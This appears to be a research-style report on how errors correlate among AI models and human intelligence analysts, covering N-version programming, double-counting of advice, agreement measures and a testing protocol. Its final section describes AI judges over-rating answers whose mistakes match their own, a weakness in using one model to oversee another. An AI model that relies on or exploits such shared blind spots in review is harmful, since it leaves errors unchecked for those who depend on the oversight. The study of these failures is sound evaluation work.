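Spiro found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.77 among three commercial models. At that level, three models are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent judges. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is close to 1/ρ, the formula's upper limit as the number of models grows.) Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent judges and ten people to 3.6.

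On these figures, a second and third model together add less than a fifth of what one more independent judge would. The White House's June 2026 order to buy from several vendors could therefore protect agencies well against losing a supplier while giving them very little independent judgement.

Even this may be too generous, because the formula covers only the scatter in the judges' errors. If every model overstates the chance of dramatic events by ten percentage points, the average will overstate it by ten points no matter how many models contribute. The formula also assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated. Intelligence analysts, moreover, seldom average numbers. They argue until they agree on wording. Unlike averaging, this gives one person who has noticed the field hospitals a chance to persuade nine who haven't.

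### Hard questions correlate errors by themselves

Two judges can make the same mistakes without sharing any source, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, each judge is wrong on 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and the two err independently on any given question. Each is wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. Both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of the easy questions and 12.25 per cent of the hard ones, or 6.25 per cent of all questions. If every question were equally hard and each judge were still wrong 20 per cent of the time, both would be wrong on 4 per cent.

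Software engineers worked out the general rule in the 1980s. Some of them hoped to make critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. This method, called N-version programming, would be extremely effective if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, described the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the proportion of all the programmers who might take the job whose programs would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

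P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the square of the average difficulty. The actual rate is higher by the variance in difficulty. In the example above, difficulty is 15 percentage points above or below its average, so the joint failure rate is 0.04 + 0.15² = 0.0625. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

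Littlewood (1996) explains why in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. For an airliner's software, for instance, landing in severe wind shear is harder than level flight in good weather. In the two-judge example, knowing that one judge is wrong raises the chance that the question was hard from 50 to 87.5 per cent, and the chance that the other judge is wrong from 20 to 31 per cent.

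Small differences in difficulty between inputs can invalidate a calculation that assumes many independent checks. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical program that failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. If the inputs varied plausibly in difficulty, it would take seventeen programs to get below that rate.

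Adding voters can make a majority vote less reliable. On inputs where more than half of the possible programs would fail, a larger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a panel of seven programs did better than any larger panel. Before the October 1973 war, most American and Israeli analysts accepted the same mistaken account of what Egypt would risk, and polling more of them would only have made that account look better supported.

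Ordinary difficulty can explain only a limited amount of correlation, though. Judges who know nothing about a yes/no question should get it wrong about half the time. If every question were either that hard or so easy that nobody missed it, and the overall error rate were 20 per cent, φ would be 0.375. A higher φ at that error rate suggests another cause, such as one judge copying the other or a piece of evidence that misleads most people who see it.

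*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the analysis to teams that use different methods and therefore find different inputs hard. How often both teams fail then depends on how much their hard inputs overlap. Suppose the analyst is wrong on 5 per cent of economic questions and 35 per cent of military ones, while the reviewer has the opposite record. If questions of each kind are equally common, both will be wrong on 5 per cent of 35 per cent, or 1.75 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. Littlewood showed that this is possible in theory for hardware as well. A red team with an overall record no better than the analyst's could thus be very useful if it were strong where the analyst was weak.

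Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a stable set of possibilities. That fairly describes radar echoes, but foreign governments choose what to hide. A government that plans a surprise attack will try to present the kind of evidence that analysts misread, so the hard questions may arrive when the stakes are highest. An estimate of joint error based on routine questions would then be too low.

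### The test with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all the programs on the same million inputs.

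Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, roughly 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

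The students had misunderstood the same things. Programs from both universities had the common faults, so sharing a teacher does not explain them, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does on a computer with limited precision. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming wrote a program with several of the common faults. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were strikingly similar.

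About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that people may tend to make the same mistakes, but also that testing may remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind. If so, normal review may have a similar effect on intelligence reports. An editor is likely to question a claim that nobody else makes and pass one that everybody makes, so the errors that survive review may be more correlated than those in the first drafts.

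The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than independence would predict, not that multiple versions are useless.

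*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, using the original specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in programs from several companies' models.

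Voting still removed individual mistakes effectively. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But one very bad program accounted for over half of all individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote one like that. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. In those groups, a majority of the programs reflected the same misconception, which voting could hardly correct.

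Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the shared specification and overlapping training text may have contributed to the common failures. For analysts, the question an official asks is something like a specification. If the official asks whether a country will invade this month, the analyst, the assistant and the red team may all answer correctly without mentioning a blockade.

### When advice repeats what the analyst already knows

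So far the two judges have given separate opinions, but an analyst with an assistant usually combines its opinion with her own. She may treat the two as independent when they rest on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues worked out how much harm it does.

In the mathematical model, an analyst has to estimate an unknown number, such as how many missiles a country has. There are many small pieces of evidence, or cues, each of which gives the true number plus some random noise. The analyst averages the cues she has seen, and the AI tool averages those in its own data. The quality of an estimate is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The background knowledge has precision τ₀, the analyst's own evidence has precision τ_H, and the tool's estimate has precision τ_A. The information overlap,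 λ, is the share of the tool's cues that the analyst already has.

Suppose the analyst has 30 cues and the tool has 20, of which 16 are also hers, so λ is 0.8. If each cue adds 0.1 to precision, τ_H is 3 and τ_A is 2. Let τ₀ be 1. When she works alone, her expected squared error, or loss, is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) = 0.250.

When she consults the tool, she gives its estimate the weight that 20 new cues would deserve, although only four are new. Her loss becomes

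1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The 1/T term is what her expected squared error would be if all the tool's cues were new to her, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Here T is 6, so her expected squared error is 0.167 + 0.089 = 0.256. A fairly accurate tool has made her estimate slightly worse. She has also become overconfident, because she believes her expected squared error has fallen by a third, to 0.167.

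To find when advice does harm in general, let S stand for τ₀ + τ_H, so that T = S + τ_A. Advice harms her if 1/T + 2λτ_A/T² is greater than 1/S. Multiplying both sides by ST² gives

ST + 2λτ_A S > T²

Because T² − ST equals Tτ_A, this simplifies to 2λS > T, which is the same as

τ_A < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

This matches the threshold that Amin and colleagues prove. In the example, the threshold is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the tool's precision of 2 falls below it. If λ is less than one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even an analyst who double-counts will benefit from the tool.

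| Overlap λ | Loss if she ignores the overlap | Loss if she allows for it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.217 |
| 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.250 |

(Her loss without the tool is 0.250 throughout.)

At an overlap of 0.8, the tool helps little, even if the analyst allows for the overlap perfectly. One reason is that it gives her a single blended figure, from which she can't fully separate the four new cues. If it showed her those four cues on their own, her loss would fall to 1/4.4, or 0.227. An assistant that lists its sources could therefore be more useful than one that only states a conclusion, provided she checks the list against what she has already read.

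A more capable tool does not necessarily overlap less with the analyst. Amin and colleagues show that if a tool takes in more cues at random from the same pool, λ stays about the same while τ_A rises. With an overlap of 0.8, the analyst in the example starts to gain once τ_A passes 2.4. Above about 3.2, the tool alone would do better than an analyst who uses it and double-counts, so the two do best together only in the narrow range between these values. The overlap can change if the tool gains access to a new kind of source or if the analyst spends her time on evidence the tool can't reach.

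Amin and colleagues assume that every cue is an honest measurement with its own independent noise. Curveball's reports about Iraq violated both assumptions. They were dishonest, analysts had counted the same evidence many times before anyone combined two opinions, and the error was not random noise that would average out. The model also assumes that the analyst knows exactly how precise she and the tool are. Experiments are needed to show whether real people double-count as she does.

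### Using advice of unknown quality

An agency that adopts a new tool will usually have to guess how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what an analyst can safely do in that position. They assume that she reasons perfectly and knows how good her own judgement is. She can also find out how closely the tool's answers match hers, because she can easily ask it many questions. But she doesn't know how closely they match the truth, because she would have to wait for events to find out.

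She wants a rule for using the tool's answers that can't make her worse off on average than ignoring them, and that will sometimes make her better off, whatever the tool's true quality within the range she thinks possible. When she is estimating a number, Y, and scores herself by squared error, a rule that adjusts her estimate in the direction of the tool's new information guarantees an improvement if and only if

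γ < δ × Var(H | Y) / Var(H)

Here H is her own judgement, scaled so that it is her best estimate of Y. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The smallest covariance she thinks possible between the tool's answer and the truth is δ, and the largest she thinks possible between the tool's errors and her own is γ. The fraction is the share of the variation in her judgement that is noise. The condition requires the strongest link she thinks possible between the tool's errors and her own to be smaller than the weakest link she thinks possible between the tool's answer and the truth, multiplied by that share.

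For example, if a quarter of the variation in the analyst's judgement is noise and δ is 0.4, then γ must be below 0.1. If 60 per cent were noise, the limit would rise to 0.24. A good analyst can tolerate less shared error than a poor one because she has less to gain from the tool.

With H on this scale, the condition simplifies to requiring that the tool's answers covary more with the truth than with her own judgement, even in the worst case. If their covariance with her judgement is 0.5 and she can guarantee a covariance of only 0.4 with the truth, she can't safely use them. She could if she had good evidence that their covariance with the truth was at least 0.6.

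Her difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the tool's quality. If she knew it, she could benefit from any new information in the answers by giving them the right weight. If the two sets of errors were uncorrelated or tended to run in opposite directions, γ would be zero or negative, and any guaranteed positive link with the truth would be enough. Byun and Wilder prove that the same condition is sufficient for some yes/no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and show that opposite errors can guarantee better estimates when the errors don't follow a bell curve.

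An intelligence agency could estimate δ for questions that recur and have clear answers, such as election results. It would have much less evidence on whether a new leader would use a nuclear weapon, and a tool's record on elections might be a poor guide to its accuracy on that question. The analyst would also have to know how accurate her own judgement was on such questions, which is hardly easier to estimate. If she can't establish that δ is above zero, she can't safely rely on the tool's answer unless she knows that it tends to err in the opposite direction from her.

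Byun and Wilder, like Amin and colleagues, treat the tool's output as an estimate for the analyst to combine with her own. But a tool can also point her to evidence. If it points her to the report about field hospitals, she can read it and judge it herself without knowing how often the tool is right.

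## How shared error is measured

To calculate joint error, researchers need to measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap. They give both judges the same questions and compare their mistakes once the answers are known. There are several ways to compare the mistakes, and they can give quite different impressions of the same pair.

### Measures for right and wrong answers

Suppose an analyst and an AI assistant each answer 100 questions with four options each, such as which of four candidates a ruling party will choose as leader. Each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 of the questions, and on 7 of those they choose the same wrong answer.

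| Measure | This pair | Independent judges with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77% | 65% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 70% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa on right/wrong patterns | 0.38 | 0 |
| κ_p, treating each answer as certain | 0.34 | 0 |
| φ | 0.38 | 0 |
| Excess joint error | 6 points | 0 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the two give the same answer, here the 70 that both get right plus the 7 shared mistakes. Its weakness is that accurate judges often agree simply because each question has only one right answer. Two independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions.

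In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by counting how often two models' answers matched on the questions both got wrong. In the example that is 7 out of 10. With k options, two judges who chose at random among the k − 1 wrong ones would match 1/(k − 1) of the time, or a third of the time with four options. One of the paper's test collections had three to ten options per question, mostly ten, which lowered the chance rate to 0.127. But this measure does not reflect how often both judges are wrong. Two judges who were both wrong on only two of 100 questions would score 100 per cent if their answers matched on those two. The measure is also useless for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

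Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, can be applied to patterns of right and wrong answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it this way to compare people with image-recognition software, and called the result error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that the judges both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, chance would produce c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). In the example c_obs is 0.80 and c_exp is 0.68, so κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa counts any two wrong answers to a question as a match, including those on the three questions where the analyst and the assistant named different wrong candidates. Kappa also depends on the judges' accuracy. If one judge is never wrong, κ is zero however the other performs, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove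 in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the form of kappa but put probabilities into it. Their κ_p replaces the two terms with

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i)p₂(i)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The sum is the chance that the judges would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its stated probabilities, and p̄ is the average probability that a judge gives to the correct option. In Goel and colleagues' example, one model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two questions, and another gives 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. Error consistency is 1.00, the maximum, because both models get the first question right and the second wrong, but κ_p is only 0.21 because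 it takes into account the probabilities they gave.

For forecasts, κ_p can understate similarity. Two forecasters who always give identical answers at 70 per cent confidence, and are right 70 per cent of the time, have a κ_p of about 0.14, even though one could be a copy of the other. Intelligence judgements often state uncertainty, so a low κ_p between an analyst and a model would be weak evidence that they think differently.

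The φ coefficient in the formula for joint error is the ordinary correlation between two lists that record each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. In the example, φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. φ equals κ when the two error rates are equal, and it can't reach 1 when they differ. Suppose the assistant improves until it makes only 10 mistakes, all of them among the analyst's 20. She can then catch none of its errors, yet φ is 0.67, the highest value those error rates allow. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, therefore also divide φ by its maximum, which would give 1 here.

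A low φ doesn't guarantee few shared mistakes either. Two independent judges who are each wrong 40 per cent of the time will both be wrong on 16 per cent of questions, more than the pair in the table. It helps to report the excess joint error, P(both wrong) − p₁p₂, alongside φ, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, researchers measure shared error by correlating the judges' residuals, each of which is an estimate minus the true value. Suppose three countries have 100, 200 and 300 missiles. An analyst estimates 120, 190 and 330, and a model estimates 110, 195 and 320. The analyst's residuals are 20, −10 and 30, the model's are 10, −5 and 20, and the two sets correlate at 0.99.

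This measure misses any constant bias, because correlation compares each residual with the judge's own average. It also depends on an accurate reference value. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted ratings made by hand, which they acknowledged are subjective. If the reference is wrong, both judges' residuals shift in the same direction. When the reference's error varies as much as each judge's, and all three errors are independent, the residuals will still correlate at 0.5.

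### Why signed errors mislead on yes/no events

Correlating two forecasters' errors overstates how much error they share when their forecasts are probabilities of a yes/no event. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is scored as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Two forecasters who say 50 per cent every time have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has taken a view that could be mistaken. Both have an error of +0.5 when an event does not happen and −0.5 when it does.

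Two skilled forecasters can make correlated errors even when the noise in their forecasts is independent. Suppose each person's forecasts average 0.3 when the event does not happen and 0.7 when it does, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. Their average error is then +0.3 when the event does not happen and −0.3 when it does. If half the events happen, this difference adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of each person's errors and the same amount to their covariance. The noise adds 0.2² = 0.04 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so the correlation is 0.09/0.13, or about 0.69.

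More generally, let q be the share of events that happen, d the gap between the average forecasts for events that happen and those that don't, and s the standard deviation of the noise. With independent noise the correlation is

r = B / (B + s²), where B = q(1 − q)(1 − d)²

If only 10 per cent of the events happen, the same two forecasters' errors will correlate at 0.45. If half happen but the forecasts average 0.1 for events that do not happen and 0.9 for those that do, the correlation is 0.20. So one pair can look more alike than another just because it is less skilled or its events are more evenly split.

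The mistake matters in practice. At a correlation of 0.69, the formula for the effective number of judges gives about 1.3 for three such forecasters. Averaging their forecasts hardly improves the squared error, because the average stays close to 0.3 or 0.7. But if the noise follows a bell curve, one forecaster lands on the wrong side of 50 per cent about 16 per cent of the time, while the average of three does so about 4 per cent of the time. An official who wanted to know which outcome was more likely would therefore gain a great deal from the other two forecasters.

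Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between commercial models is based on signed errors across 568 yes/no questions, which Spiro did not separate by outcome. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 came from earlier research, not from people forecasting those questions. So the finding that three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, and three people to 2.1, may reflect differences in method as well as independence. The models could still share a lot of error, but the 0.77 figure is not a measure of how much.

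The remedy is to correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so subtracting it doesn't change the correlation. In the example, the correlation falls to zero in both groups. The forecasts of the two who always say 50 per cent don't vary, so they correctly yield no correlation. Researchers who want a single figure can subtract each forecaster's average for a group from that forecaster's forecasts in it, then correlate the remainders across both groups.

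Evaluators should also compute the correlation between pairs of human forecasters, using the same method and the same questions. Two people who read the same accurate polls will give forecasts that rise and fall together, even among questions that had the same outcome, so some correlation reflects good evidence that they share. The human pairs show how much of this to expect among people who work from a common record.

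### Other sources of spurious correlation

Uneven difficulty correlates errors by itself, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, therefore rejects independence as the baseline for comparing models. Ali instead gives each model a skill θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

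where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Simulated answers from this formula show how much apparent structure skill and difficulty can produce, and only an excess over that needs another explanation.

A simpler approach is to compare judges only on questions of similar difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) rates a question's difficulty by the share of other models that answer it correctly. That would be risky here, because if every model has learned the same false belief, the question will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared error the researcher is trying to measure. Ratings based on people who haven't used the tool would be safer.

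Some questions have one wrong answer that is especially tempting to people as well as models. In *DialToM* (2026), untrained participants who answered wrongly tended to choose the same option. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test about proverbs, an average of 65 per cent of models' wrong answers to an Arabic item fell on the most popular wrong option, compared with 33 per cent if they had been spread evenly. If the other wrong answers were split equally, two models drawing independently from that distribution would match 48 per cent of the time, so a chance rate of one third would be too low. But *ADAGE*'s 33 per cent baseline is also too low when few models are wrong. For example, if three models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option will get 63 per cent of the choices on average.

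Models may also prefer answer options in certain positions. Ali found that one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81 per cent of the time. Ali reorders the options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every arrangement. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares shared wrong answers with a chance baseline that preserves each model's overall preferences.

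Faulty answer keys can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two judges err independently on 10 per cent of yes/no questions, and the key is wrong on 5 per cent. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 14 per cent of questions, and both appear wrong on 5 per cent, which gives a φ of 0.25 even though their true errors are uncorrelated. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) notes that a bad label largely cancels out in a ranking because it lowers every model's score at once, but it doesn't cancel out in a measure of shared error. Switching to a newer test doesn't always help, because later tests inherit errors from older ones, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports.

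Finally, a model may have seen the outcome of a question in training. If two models have learned the answers to half the questions and err independently on 40 per cent of the rest, their φ will be 0.25. A person who has seen none of the answers and errs independently will have a φ of zero with either model, so the models will look more alike than they are. Spiro tried to correct for this by removing questions that all three models got right with more than 95 per cent confidence, 27 per cent of the total, and the correlation hardly changed. But the filter also removes questions that were just easy, and it misses those where only two of the models had seen the outcome. It is safer to use questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

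### Obstacles inside an agency

An intelligence agency can ask its questions in advance, but few of them resolve clearly, and a forecast of war within five years can take five years to score.

Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The share of pairs in which two models each accept both claims is therefore a minimum for how often they accept the same false claim, and it can be calculated without knowing which claim is true. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and the check reveals the 6 in which they also both accept the true one. The check would miss the shared error if two assistants consistently described preparations for an invasion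 as an exercise, because neither would contradict itself.

Analysts also express probabilities in words. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent, so when two analysts write "likely", one may mean 58 per cent and the other 78. Much of an estimate is explanation, which has no probability attached.

Outcomes can be disputed, for instance when a government denies ordering a cyberattack. Policy can also change them. If an analyst and a model both warn of an invasion, and the warning leads to a threat that deters it, both will be recorded as wrong. The agency will therefore count each joint warning that succeeds in this way as a shared error, even though the analyst and the model both correctly identified the danger.

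Shared error also becomes harder to measure over time, because once analysts use an assistant every day, it is hard to find out what they would have thought without it. Even an analyst who closes the tool before making a forecast may have read its summary of the same crisis the previous week. A high correlation between her errors and the tool's could then come from shared sources or from her earlier reading of its output.

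### A workable protocol

An agency could deal with most of these problems by collecting forecasts before the outcome and keeping them sealed:

1. A small team outside the analytic desks writes questions with a deadline and a named source for the answer. It favours events within six months that the government is unlikely to influence, such as votes and appointments.
2. Two analysts separately record a probability for each question before consulting the assistant on it. They also note whether they have recently read its output on the topic.
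3. On the same day, the team puts the same wording to the assistant and to a second company's model, in a fresh session for each question. It records the model version and which files the model could search.
4. The team seals all the forecasts. The analysts may then use the assistant and record a revised probability, which the team seals separately.
5. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decides each outcome and marks those that are disputed or that policy may have changed. The team runs the analysis with and without them.
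6. The team reports φ, the excess joint error and the correlation within each outcome group for human–human, human–model and model–model pairs.

To calculate φ, the team can count a forecast as wrong if it falls on the wrong side of 50 per cent. For rare events, this rule will treat most sensible low-probability forecasts as "no" answers, so the within-outcome correlation will be more informative, provided enough of the events happen.

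The groups must also be similar in panel size and in how their answers are processed. Shi and colleagues found that, because of old data, their unassisted panels had about seven answers per question on one test, while the assisted panels had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the difference in size reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another test, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in unexpected formats, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. They corrected both problems before publishing.

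### How many questions are enough

Suppose the agency wants to know whether φ between an analyst and a model is 0.2 or 0.4, and each is wrong on 20 per cent of questions. At that error rate the standard error of φ is about 1.13/√n for n questions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.13 / 0.2)² ≈ 250

In 250 questions, the two would both be wrong about 18 times if φ were 0.2 and about 26 times if it were 0.4, so distinguishing these values would depend on about eight shared mistakes. More accurate judges make fewer mistakes to compare, so the agency would need about 400 questions if each were wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

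Even with 250 questions, the estimate of φ would have a margin of error of about ±0.14. Klein and colleagues found similar imprecision for kappa in simulations, with an interval about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000 trials. The agency would need about 500 questions per pair to distinguish a human–model φ of 0.4 from a human–human φ of 0.2 if each pair answered a separate set, but probably fewer if both pairs answered the same questions.

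These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, but agencies tend to ask several about the same crisis. If questions come in groups of five and the results within a group correlate at 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.8, from 250 to 450. Collecting 450 would take about 90 weeks at five resolved questions a week. The supplier may well have replaced the model by then, and the agency could safely test the new model on the old questions only if the model's training data ended before the outcomes were known.

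## Tests that compare the errors of AI models and people

Several research teams have applied measures like these to public questions with known answers. Most compared AI models with each other, which helps show what an agency would gain by buying from several suppliers. Others compared models with people, and those results matter more to a red team because they indicate how many of a model's mistakes a person might catch.

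### Models compared with other models

Kim and colleagues used AI models' answers from two public leaderboards, one from the AI company Hugging Face and one from Stanford University. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 per cent on Stanford's. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, the figures would have been 13 and 33 per cent.

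A Google model and a model from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Stanford questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that, on the Stanford questions, two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to about 52 per cent if each were one standard deviation less accurate.

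Goel and colleagues found the same trend using κ_p, which accounts for the probabilities models give. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On both question collections, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this trend, though how much is unclear. They can create apparent shared errors, and they matter more for accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions. A model that scores 60 has 40 recorded errors, of which at most 3 come from the key. A model that scores 90 has only 10 recorded errors, and up to 3 of those could come from the key.

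Spiro tested forecasts by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give probabilities for 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77, but using signed errors on yes/no events exaggerates such figures. The same test gave simpler and more convincing evidence of shared error, because all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

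A vote among models gives a better idea of how much harm shared errors do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent right, but a majority vote among all 15 got only 84.3 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

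The vote included some weak models, one of which scored only 57.7 per cent, but most of the loss came from models failing on the same questions. If the 15 models had made their mistakes independently, with the accuracy each one actually had, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. The average model scored about 75 per cent, so an agency that didn't know which model was best would still have done better to poll all 15 than to pick one at random.

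Manrique and colleagues also report that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If this figure is the share that chose the most common wrong option, it overstates the agreement, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100 per cent. Some shared failures occurred because the models all lacked the same document, not because they shared a misconception. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data.

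### Possible reasons for the shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested whether models make the same errors because they come from the same company or have the same architecture (the basic design of the network). On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture raised it by 7.6. On the Stanford questions, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Models of similar size also matched more often. But in the Hugging Face data, even pairs that shared neither company nor architecture gave the same wrong answer to roughly 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong, three times the chance rate. An agency that avoids buying two models from one company will therefore remove only a small part of the overlap.

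The Colombian test seems to support this conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, which put Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They inferred that ability matters more than vendor. However, their measure also counts agreement on right answers, so the two most accurate models would tend to be grouped together even if their mistakes were unrelated.

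Goel and colleagues looked at three other explanations. Question difficulty explained little, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Architecture may not explain much either, since models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, did not appear different enough to solve the problem of similar mistakes. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. This fits the idea that later training pushes models towards the same answers, but companies that do more of it may differ in other ways. A better test would start with one partly trained model and vary only the later stages of training.

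None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shared training text, the most obvious possible cause of correlated errors. Researchers could train otherwise identical small models on separate collections of text and see whether their errors diverge. If shared text is the main cause, an agency might gain more independence from a model trained on its own archive than from buying a third commercial model, even if the archive-trained model were less accurate.

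### One model checking another

Shared mistakes matter most when one model reviews another's work, as might happen under the CIA's plan to have AI both draft judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

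In one case, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, answering 51 per cent correctly compared with 41 per cent for the small Qwen model.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. An AI reviewer of intelligence drafts could therefore do harm by passing an error it shares with the analyst, or by objecting to a correct judgement that it would not have reached.

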